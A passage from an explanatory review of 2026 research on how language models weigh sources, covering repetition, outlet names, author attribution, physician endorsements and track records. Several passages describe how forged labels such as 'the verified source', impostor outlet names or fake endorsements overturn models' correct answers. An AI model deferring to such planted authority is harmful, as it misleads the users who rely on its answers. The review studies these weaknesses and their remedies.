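Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred sources, and gave the users' version extra support in three ways. A hypothetical example helps in judging the results. Suppose the agency is right 95% of the time, each user is right 80% of the time, and the users haven't copied each other. When the agency contradicts one user, the odds that the agency is right are (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.8), or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. If a second user agrees with the first, the probability falls by about 28 points, to 54%. If the first user just repeats the claim, it stays at 83%.

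| What the model sees against the agency's record | Average change in preference (points) | Change in the calculation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the record | 33.9 | 28 |
| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 | 28 |
| One user, with the record shown twice | 30.0 | 0 |

Every model switched to the users' version in the first and third cases, while the models kept to the agency's version in the second. The size of the ideal change depends on the invented accuracy figures, but it should always be the same in the first two rows and zero in the third. The models responded to how often the text appeared, and the number of people behind it made little difference. People show a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate when they hear it again.

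Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, as a teacher and trained a second copy on 1,500 conflicts. It was trained to give the same answer probabilities when one record appeared twice as the teacher gave when each appeared once. A smaller part of the training objective kept the two copies similar on conflicts without repetition.

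Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Both figures come from conflicts between a government source and no source, where the repetition effect fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points and the preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, so the training also worked on types of source it hadn't included.

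The remedy has a drawback that doesn't show up in the headline figures. After training, the model treated two users who each had a copy of the text more like two users listed above a single copy, so the second user counted for little in either layout. That is a mistake if the users checked separately rather than one copying the other, and learning to discount repeated text doesn't teach a model to tell these cases apart.

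### Real names on equivalent texts

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used the names of real news outlets, journals and shops. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Phi-4, from six providers. For news, they generated pairs of short articles on the same topic. For research, they paraphrased the same title and abstract twice. They varied the publisher's name on each text and asked the model which article met higher journalistic standards, or which paper better suited a university seminar. The wording differed slightly within each pair, but over many pairings only the name could consistently favour one publisher.

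Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the publishers similarly. The preferences also depended on the subject. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons when they were about health and medicine but only 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This pattern looks more like Walton's field question, whether a source's expertise covers the claim, than a fixed ranking of prestige, which couldn't produce it. The match was imperfect, since a physics and mathematics journal called *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist translation conference for papers in computational linguistics.

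Other results are harder to defend because they depend on how the label describes the same source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also treated a publisher's age differently depending on whether the label gave the founding year or the number of years since then. If a model recognises a source by the look of its name, an impostor can choose a similar name and benefit from the source's reputation.

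### What models say and what they choose

Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the preferences the models showed when resolving conflicts. They made 15 comparisons per model, or 195 in total. In 139 cases, the model favoured the same source both times, and its preference was significantly stronger when asked directly. In 38, the model had a significant preference for one source when asked and for the other when resolving conflicts. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models to favour young people over old people when resolving conflicts, but both favoured old people when asked.

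Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with real names. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news accounts with fewer followers when asked about the accounts, but accounts with more followers when choosing between articles. Most models also had stronger preferences when asked about sources directly than when choosing between articles. For the political news outlets, the standard deviation of GPT-4.1-Mini's preference percentages, a measure of how unevenly it chose among outlets, was 29 points when it compared outlets directly and 18 when it chose between articles. For a small DeepSeek model built on Llama, the figures were 21 and 4, so source names affected its choice of articles much less than its direct answers suggested.

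The gap isn't surprising, because a model asked about credibility sees only the outlets' names, while a model choosing between articles also sees the text. Even a model's rating of a text may not reliably predict how the model will use it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) kept texts the same and changed only the line naming the source. Changing the source could shift a model's ratings slightly, but across 209 matched groups, the model corrected its earlier answer every time it was wrong, under both of the labels compared. Scores like those Yang and Menczer collected are therefore stronger evidence of what models have learned about outlets than of which outlet a model will follow in an answer.

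### Left-leaning outlets and left-leaning content

Researchers often report that language models favour left-leaning news. Khan and colleagues studied what explains such findings, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that publishes one article each from the left, the centre and the right on every event. They asked the model to choose the article that best met journalistic standards. The model saw the outlets' names in one condition and no names in another. In three more conditions, the researchers swapped the names, so that an article from a right-leaning outlet might appear under the name of a left-leaning one.

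Swapping the outlet names clearly changed which articles most of the larger models chose. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models, which had weak source preferences, chose much more evenly.

If a study shows a model real articles with their bylines and the model picks the left-leaning ones, much of the choice may depend on the names, so the study has not shown that the model prefers left-leaning arguments. Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning articles, so the content probably accounts for some of the skew too. Hiding the names tests the effect of content better, although a model might still recognise a well-known article or an outlet's style.

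The models may still be politically biased, because a preference for left-leaning outlets could itself be political. It could also reflect those outlets' reputation for accuracy, since expert raters score them higher on average. A label swap can't separate these explanations, because it changes an outlet's politics and its reputation together. A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that experts rate equally. Yang and Menczer's subtraction comes close to this, and most of their models still showed some bias after it, though the study measured ratings rather than choices.

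In the remaining condition, the prompt told the model to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article. This did little to reduce the skew, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning or centrist articles. The same models could follow instructions in another task. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when told to choose on price, up from 48%. But prices are listed, while an article's quality has to be judged, and the outlet's name may already have affected that judgment. Removing the names is more reliable than asking a model to disregard them, but it also removes any legitimate information they provide.

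The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had high counts and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. Appearing often with the phrase doesn't explain the preferences by itself, but the counts don't distinguish documents that praised an outlet from those that criticised it.

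### Is a preference for institutions a mistake?

When two records are equally plausible, the source is the only evidence about which one is right. A civil registry has procedures for recording births and an anonymous account usually has none, so it is reasonable to favour the registry. Models' preference for such sources may even be too weak. Under the invented accuracy figures above, if the registry and a single user give different dates, the probability that the registry's date is right should rise from 50% to 83%. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points.

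Schuster and colleagues take no position on how a model should rank sources. They regard trust in institutions as generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own circumstances than the official account. A model with a general preference for government sources would be right to favour a health ministry over a patient on how often a drug causes side effects, but wrong to do so on whether the drug gave that patient a headache.

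Popularity is weaker evidence. A large newspaper has more to lose from a mistake and more readers to notice it, but people also follow accounts for entertainment. A preference for high follower counts is also easy to exploit, because people can buy followers.

The more serious worry is that a name may outweigh evidence the model can see. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed vision-language models, which take images as well as text, screenshots of news articles and changed only the masthead. In the model they examined most closely, credibility scores for eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. They consider the model's preference mostly warranted, with errors on particular outlets. For example, the model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the expert ratings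 had them the other way round.

They then gave each outlet a well-sourced and a suspicious version of the same article. The masthead affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the content did, and a reputable outlet with a suspicious article still passed as credible. That is defensible, because the question was whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and one bad article is limited evidence against a newspaper with a long record. But it is much stronger evidence against the claim in that article, and a model that believed the claim because of the masthead would be making a mistake.

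### Beyond invented sources and forced choices

Tests with invented sources show how a model treats a type of source, but real sources also have histories. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may fail in particular cases, as when Hovland and Weiss's students trusted Oppenheimer, an individual, over the newspaper *Pravda*. They also used equally plausible English records about simple facts. The results therefore don't show how much a government label would help an implausible claim, or how a model would handle a dispute like the one over aspartame, in which both sides are institutions that disagree partly about values.

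Forced choices rule out answers a good chatbot might give, such as reporting both dates and who gave each, or explaining why the registry is more likely to be right. The models in Schuster and colleagues' tests also had no chance to reason before answering. The strength of a model's preference for one source might not predict whether it would present both fairly in a paragraph or omit the less favoured one.

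*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on trivia questions they could answer freely. It then repeated the questions with a note that credited a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. Source labels can therefore also affect some newer models, and answers to questions that aren't multiple-choice.

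Any note containing an answer might have some effect, so the researchers also varied the note's wording when testing the five open models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and a "verified" source changed the most. Most models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from the source than from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three of the open models, the researchers could suppress deference to the source by altering the model's internal activity, with much less effect on deference to the user. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave it just as likely to defer to a document.

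This deference is harder to defend than a preference for a civil registry, because readers can't tell from the word "verified" who checked the answer or how, and anyone can write it on a web page. If a model gives its original answer a 90% chance of being right, a contrary report should change that answer only if the report is more than nine times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. There is little reason to think that's true of a report from an unnamed source.

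Real search results show a source's name alongside dates, web addresses and competing pages. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) therefore tests the effect of swapping source labels on pairs of results shown to a search agent, which is closer to how people encounter these preferences in practice.

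## How a named author changes the rating of an argument

An argument gives its reasons, so a reader can judge much of it without knowing who wrote it. The author's name should therefore matter less than the source does when a model has to choose between two records with different birth dates and has little else to go on. Researchers have tested this by swapping the author labels on arguments.

### "A person from China"

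Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

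When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Across the whole dataset, agreement fell most in DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, by 6.2 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek, 14.2 in Grok 2 and 2.6 in o3-mini, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. Agreement did not visibly fall on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to "a person from China".

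An extreme example is a statement calling for the recognition of Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek rated it 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of an argument for universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% under "a person" to 0% under "a person from the USA".

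Germani and Spitale suggest that the models work out which view the named person would probably hold and then judge the statement against that view. This explains the two examples better than a general dislike of Chinese or American people would, but a few striking explanations can't show how often it happens. The meaning of 0% agreement is also unclear, because the model may have been rating how likely a Chinese person was to make the statement rather than whether the statement is right. The University of Zurich called the result "a deep, hidden bias" in its press release, but that description fits only if the models were rating whether the statements were right.

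### One argument under two letterheads

Loi began with an exploratory audit of 26 conversations, in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the strength of a policy argument from 0 to 1 when it was attributed to a series of German or Swiss names. In one conversation, Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional debt limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named author was Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. Its stated reason was that his change of position made the case more credible. In another, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the named author was Saskia Esken, co-chair of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. An unexpected position therefore raised the rating in one case and lowered it in the other.

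However, successive ratings in one conversation can influence each other. In two conversations about AI regulation, Sonnet 4's ratings of the same argument varied by 0.25 and 0.30. They varied by only 0.03 in a run where the auditing program deleted the earlier answers before giving each new name. This is only one run, but it suggests that much of the variation came from Sonnet 4 seeing the names side by side.

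Loi's second study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), avoids this problem by making a separate request for every rating. He registered the plan publicly in advance. The study uses six fixed texts, one on each side of three topics: US AI policy, Germany's debt limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Loi attributed each text to paired sources, usually ones expected to hold different positions. He collected 2,976 usable ratings from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and an evaluation system called Jev.

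In his main example, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap in favour of College Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | 0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.021 |

Suppose each rating were the quality of the text plus a fixed bonus or penalty for the source. The gap between the two sources' ratings would then be the same for both texts, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels out the text's quality. The gaps here are 0.280 and −0.021. They differ by 0.301, which statisticians call the interaction, so fixed bonuses or penalties can't produce all four ratings, however much the texts differ in quality.

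The scale stops at 1, so the civil-rights argument, which already scored 0.742, could rise by at most 0.258. A fixed bonus of 0.280 would have given it an impossible score of 1.022 under College Republicans. But its score fell slightly, so it is unlikely that the ceiling fully explains the result.

A constant preference for College Republicans may still contribute to the gaps. A fixed bonus of about 0.13 for that source, plus about 0.15 for whichever source suits the text, would reproduce both gaps. The interaction therefore shows that a constant preference can't be the only cause, but it doesn't show how large that preference is, if there is one.

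It also doesn't show why the name matters more for one text. Sol may have marked the national-security argument down because it was unexpected from an anti-war group, because it treated CODEPINK as inexpert, or because it treated the attribution to CODEPINK as doubtful. Its written evaluation did include doubts about the attribution. Loi thinks the evidence supports fit between source and argument as an explanation, but he didn't vary fit separately from familiarity, expertise or authenticity. One comparison counts against a simple rule about political sides. Loi had placed the far-right AfD and the Junge Liberale, a liberal youth organisation, on the same side of the debt debate, but the gap between their ratings from Sonnet 4.5 still depended on the text.

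Not every system behaved like Sol. Loi treats an interaction above 0.05 as worth noting. Sonnet 4.5, Sol and Sonnet 5 each exceeded that threshold in at least one German and one Swiss comparison, while GPT-4o and Jev stayed below it in every comparison.

Loi's study has no condition without a named author, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses a design that could settle this, in which each model first scores the material with no label and the researchers measure how far each labelled score differs from that one.

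*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) does include posts with no author. Its researchers gave language models personas and had them react to posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. On the economy, household costs and immigration, the name of Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox, lowered ratings by 0.10 to 0.19, while the other two names lowered them by no more than 0.07. On corruption, all three names lowered ratings by at least 0.17. This looks like a general penalty for Abascal plus a penalty that depends on the subject, and a similar mixture would fit Sol's ratings. However, the models were playing characters, so the penalties may reflect the models' predictions of how people react.

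### Scientists, spiritual leaders and physicians

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested the fit between speaker and message using statements that have no content to assess, such as one that describes "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". An earlier experiment had shown such statements to people in 24 countries and attributed them to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan gave six models the same statements and speakers that 301 of those participants had seen, and asked for credibility ratings from 1 to 7. Each model answered once in the role of each participant and once as itself, for a total of twelve conditions.

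The human participants rated the scientist higher than the spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of the twelve model conditions and tied in the other two. Guan then replaced the New Age vocabulary with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", keeping the sentences just as meaningless. With the new wording, the scientist scored higher in ten conditions and tied in one, while one still leaned towards the spiritual leader. GPT-5, answering as itself, had rated the spiritual leader 0.92 higher and now rated the scientist 0.36 higher. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the spiritual leader.

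People's deference to a physicist on spiritual matters is hard to defend, since it ignores Walton's question about whether the expert's field covers the claim. The models matched speakers to vocabulary, which only seems more sensible, because a physicist who strings together physics words without saying anything deserves no more belief than a guru who does the same with words like "cosmos". Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

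In another of Guan's experiments, the speakers had no titles. Two invented villagers forecast river levels for 20 weeks, and one was right in 18 of them and the other in 10. Five of the six models gave natural explanations of village events 18 to 30 points more credence, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. That could be because the models had already almost ruled out spirits. When Guan told them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, four of the five still responded more to the forecaster's record for natural explanations than for spiritual ones.

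Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested endorsements that came without an argument. They gave 11 fairly small open models multiple-choice questions from four datasets in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question had nine versions: one with no endorsement, four in which somebody endorsed the right answer, and four in which somebody endorsed a wrong one. For medicine, the endorsers ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

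A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help.

| Endorser | Change when the endorsed answer is right (points) | Change when it is wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model scored 92.4% when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong one, and it was also more confident in its answers after the wrong endorsement. Mammen and colleagues say that a first-year student's correct endorsement had almost no effect, but their results show a fall of 12.7 points, as if the student's endorsement counted against the answer.

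They call the general pattern authority bias. But the model saw only someone's endorsement, with no explanation to assess, and a physician's endorsement is good evidence about a medical question. If the questions physicians got right and wrong were typical, their endorsements would raise this model's accuracy overall as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time. The student's endorsements would lower it no matter how often the student was right. The physician result is worrying mainly because anyone can type "a physician thinks the answer is B", whether or not it's true.

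Mammen and colleagues also found that models trained to reason were no less susceptible than the others. But the researchers read the answer probabilities directly, without letting the models write anything first, so the result doesn't show how those models would answer after reasoning about the question.

### Should the author count at all?

One response to these results is to keep authors out of the evaluation. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study on idw, a German science news service, advises users to "force the focus away from the sources" by asking the model to score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. It also suggests asking the same question with and without a source and treating any change in the result as likely bias. There is a good case for keeping authors out, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote them, and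 a forged name can't influence a reader who never sees it. Deleting the name is safer than telling the model to ignore it, since that instruction did little in Khan and colleagues' test.

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) defends the opposite view. Publication in a demanding journal is evidence that a philosophy paper's reasoning is good, and so is knowing that a respected colleague chose its words. This evidence helps a reader decide which papers to read closely, but it should matter much less once the reader has checked each step of the argument.

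For Loi, whether the author matters depends on how much of the argument a reader can check. He agrees that the author is irrelevant to a mathematical proof, where readers can check everything. But most claims that AI systems encounter are testimony, which they can't verify themselves, so the speaker's expertise and motives are part of the evidence. Many arguments combine testimony with steps that readers can check. Anyone can check the division that converts JECFA's aspartame limit into cans of diet cola, but most readers have to take the amount of aspartame in a can on trust. Loi thinks a model should ignore the source when assessing the division, consider it when assessing the amount, and show where it did each.

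He calls the source-blind approach "Platonic", because it assumes that somebody already knows the correct standard of reasoning and can impose it. His alternative is a "Liberal" epistemic constitution, where "Liberal" has nothing to do with party politics. It sets procedures and leaves conclusions open. Loi adapts the test for a procedure from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: could people who want a cooperative, self-correcting search for truth reasonably reject it? He derives eight principles from the test:

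- Transparency: give the reasons for a judgment, including any judgment about the source.
- Costly signals: give extra weight to a statement that costs its speaker something, if the cost is real and is a reason to trust it.
- Responsiveness to challenge: answer objections with reasons.
- Revisability: change position for good reasons but not under social pressure.
- Calibration: express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports.
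- Provenance: show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a search.
- Fair representation: describe the sides in a dispute without distorting or omitting any.
- Resistance to gaming: don't let a change of rhetorical framing change the verdict.

To apply the principle about what a source stands to lose, a model has to assess what position the source would be expected to take, what it would lose by departing from that position, whether the claim can be checked or has to be taken on trust, and what the source is in a position to know. The same reasoning has to apply to progressive and conservative sources, and to companies and their critics. Expectations have to come from a source's documented commitments and record. Nationality is neither, so under this rule DeepSeek would not have lowered its rating of the Taiwan statement because the author was Chinese.

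### The CODEPINK case under Loi's rules

Sol's single score for the national-security argument combines the answers to three questions: how good the argument is, how credible CODEPINK is on the subject, and whether CODEPINK wrote it. Loi wants a separate answer to each.

Sol had good reason to doubt the authorship, since an experimenter had supplied the name, but that doubt doesn't count against the argument, whose reasoning is the same under either name. Expertise might justify some gap in ratings if the text relied on facts about security that readers had to take on trust, and if College Republicans were more likely to know those facts. It isn't obvious that a student group would be, and Sol would have to identify the premises that depend on such knowledge.

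If CODEPINK really had written the text, the principle about statements against interest would tend to favour it, because an anti-war group that argues for national security risks annoying its own supporters. So a genuine letter gives some reason to raise confidence in the claims, and a forged one gives no reason to change the rating of the argument. Neither case supports a score of 0.359 compared with 0.639.

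A civil-rights argument from College Republicans was presumably also meant to be unexpected, but it lost only 0.021. Perhaps that position is less surprising for them, or the model applied a stricter standard to CODEPINK. Loi's symmetry rule would require a reason for the difference, and the ratings don't include one.

### Objections

The rules may be too loose to enforce. Loi accepts that two systems could follow all of them and reach different judgments, and that a gap in scores between sources isn't in itself a violation. A model could defend almost any score with a plausible explanation about costs, as Sonnet 4 might have done for Lindner and Esken. An auditor would have to judge that explanation, and Loi leaves the standards for doing so to future work. The transparency principle only partly solves this because, as Loi acknowledges, a model's explanation may not reflect what produced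 its score.

Loi's case against the Platonic approach also seems too quick. He argues that fixed rules must either treat every departure from an expected position alike or list the cost of each one in advance, an endless task. But a rule can be fixed while its inputs vary. Bayesian models of source trust, for example, use one formula for everybody and different probabilities for each source, and Loi's own symmetry rule has the same form. The real disagreement may be about who estimates the inputs. The Liberal approach is vulnerable here too, because a model's idea of what CODEPINK or a Chinese citizen would say comes largely from the training text that gave it its stereotypes.

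The most practical difficulty is forgery. If a model gives extra credit to statements that go against their author's interest, people can exploit this by putting a convenient argument under an opponent's name. Loi tells the model to report its uncertainty when it can't confirm an attribution, but a chatbot can hardly ever confirm who wrote pasted text, so the principle would seldom apply where people are most likely to abuse it.

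A cautious compromise is to have a model score the argument before it sees the name, then reveal the name and require it to explain any change in the score. This would keep evidence about the source without letting it affect the first reading. It wouldn't work for a bare endorsement like the physician's, because the model has no argument to score and must decide how much weight to give that kind of person's word.

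## Track record, independence and repetition

A professional title is usually a stand-in for how often a source has been right and whether it looked into the matter itself, which are both harder to find out. Zhang and colleagues gave models those facts directly, in 500 invented scenarios with anonymous sources, and measured which facts changed the models' answers.

In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00, and two observers disagree about whether it was later in the upper or the lower cabinet. The text also shows how eight earlier reports by each observer compared with trusted checks. In one request, the model must identify the observer with the better track record. In another, it must judge which location at 14:00 the evidence supports better. Each of 13 models received 48 requests per scenario. Every request started a fresh conversation, so naming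 the better observer couldn't prompt a model to follow that observer.

### Exchanging two track records

In the first version of the main test, the observer who says "upper cabinet" was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the one who says "lower cabinet" in 4 of 8. In the second version, the researchers exchange the two histories and change nothing else. The effect of the swap is

P(chooses "lower", with the better history behind "lower") − P(chooses "lower", with the better history behind "upper")

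A model that always follows the better history scores 100 points, and one that ignores the histories scores 0. The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios and includes two tests of timing, described below.

| Model | Names the better source (%) | History swap (points) | Event time (points) | Text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
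| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All six models could identify which source had the better track record, but they ranged from ignoring it to relying on it completely. The gap remains when the analysis includes only scenarios in which the model correctly identified the better source. For Qwen3.5-27B, the swap effect was 0.7 points with or without this restriction.

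Still, naming the better source is an easy test. When the two histories were equal, Qwen3.8-27B recognised this in at most 3% of cases, and it recovered both exact counts only 36% of the time. Incomplete reading may therefore explain part of the gap in some models. Adding the exact counts to the text raised the swap effect above 20 points in Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, but the effect stayed at 0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

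The comparison between companies is also complicated by differences in settings. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning switched off and used the providers' own settings for the commercial ones, which could explain some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol.

### Why a bigger change can be a mistake

Zhang and colleagues don't mark either location as correct. If the two reports were the only evidence, the odds would favour the better source by 7 to 1, and an ideal reasoner would switch every time. But if the 10:00 record showed the binder in the upper cabinet, and the odds are better than 7 to 1 that nobody has moved it since, the ideal answer is "upper" in both versions and the ideal score is 0. The observers' reports also give only part of the binder's label, so they might concern a different binder.

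So Qwen3.8-27B's zero isn't necessarily an error, but it would be a strange policy, since the scenarios also cover schedules, permissions, quantities and other things that change at very different rates.

A different part of the benchmark gives a firmer standard. Here two messages agree with each other, and both observers have the same history, either 7 of 8 or 4 of 8. The messages come either from two original records or from one shared record. Sources that are right only half the time provide no evidence either way, so it shouldn't matter whether their records are separate. The averages and interactions that Zhang and colleagues report imply the following effects of having separate records:

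| Model | Both sources right 7 times in 8 (points) | Both sources right 4 times in 8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | −4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the most sensitive to independence on average, but much of that sensitivity was to sources whose histories gave no reason to believe them. Grok 4.3 comes closest to the ideal pattern, since independence affected its answers mainly when the sources were good. Independence had a small effect on GPT-6 Sol's answers when the sources were good, which may be defensible too. The model relied so heavily on the histories that one source with a good record was probably enough to decide its answer, so a second could add little.

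### Shared origins, event times and text order

Another test changes the messages one step at a time. At first, one messenger passes on one record. Then the same messenger repeats it, then a second messenger passes on the same record, and finally the second messenger passes on a separate record instead. For an ideal reasoner, neither the repetition nor the second messenger's report of the same record should make the claim more credible, but the separate record should if the sources are at all reliable.

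| Model | Same messenger repeats it (points) | Second messenger, same record (points) | Second messenger, separate record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

The separate record had the largest effect in all six models. This is a better result than in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, where repetition reversed the ranking of sources. One likely reason is that these scenarios explicitly identify the original record each message cites, which web pages rarely do. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite mistake and accepted a claim less readily after the messenger repeated it, although the evidence hadn't changed.

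The timing tests vary when a reported event happened and where the report appears in the prompt. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted 10:00 record, so it shouldn't override that record, while a report about 12:00 might describe a real change. A model should therefore give event time a lot of weight and ignore text order. GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 came close to this. Event time shifted Qwen3.5-27B's responses by 52.3 points, but the model also favoured whichever passage came last by 43.7 points. InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, favoured the first passage by 39.4 points.

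An average can also understate the order effect in some cases. GPT-5.4's 13.8 points is the average of a 1.7-point effect for reports about 08:00 and a 26.0-point effect for reports about 12:00.

When the researchers added a trusted record of the binder's location at 14:00, every model in the first table answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. The models differ much more when they have to weigh conflicting evidence.

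### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgment

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons a model might not follow the better source. The model may misjudge how reliable the source is, or it may judge correctly but not use that judgment. The study attaches claims to real news outlets with known reliability scores and asks models to rate each outlet before they reconsider their answers. Models did not change their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. Larger and newer models were better at accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, but no better at using source reliability. They may have improved because they knew more facts, which wouldn't help with claims too recent or obscure for them to have learned.

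*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) leaves less room for misjudgment because it states the source's accuracy as a number. Gemma and Qwen models answered four-option questions after a source had suggested an answer. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. If the source is never right, an ideal reasoner would rule out its suggestion. Both models still moved substantially towards the suggested answer in each case. They also moved further for a source with a stated accuracy of 1% than for one with 5%, even though its suggestion was less likely to be right.

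### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get models to use information they could already identify. They added text just before the question in all 500 scenarios and measured the effect of the history swap again in three Qwen models.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B (points) | Qwen3.5-27B (points) | Qwen3.6-27B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
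| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts plus a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, but organising those facts by source added little. The rule was to consider each source's history, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent and when events took place, and not to count repeated reports as corroboration or decide by text order alone. It raised the two models' sensitivity to track record by a further 39.2 and 47.2 points.

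The rule names track record as something to consider, so part of the gain comes simply from models following it. It doesn't specify how much weight a history of 7 in 8 should get against the 10:00 record, so a model could follow the rule and still give the history too much weight. The additions also had side effects. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report originally made almost no difference, but after the restatement it lowered acceptance of the claim by 26 points. Qwen3.5-9B still ignored track record, but adding the rule to the organised facts raised its response to separate records from 36 to 58 points.

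Irrelevant text alone cut Qwen3.5-27B's order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so some of the improvement seen with restated facts did not come from the facts.

### Four copies and four pieces

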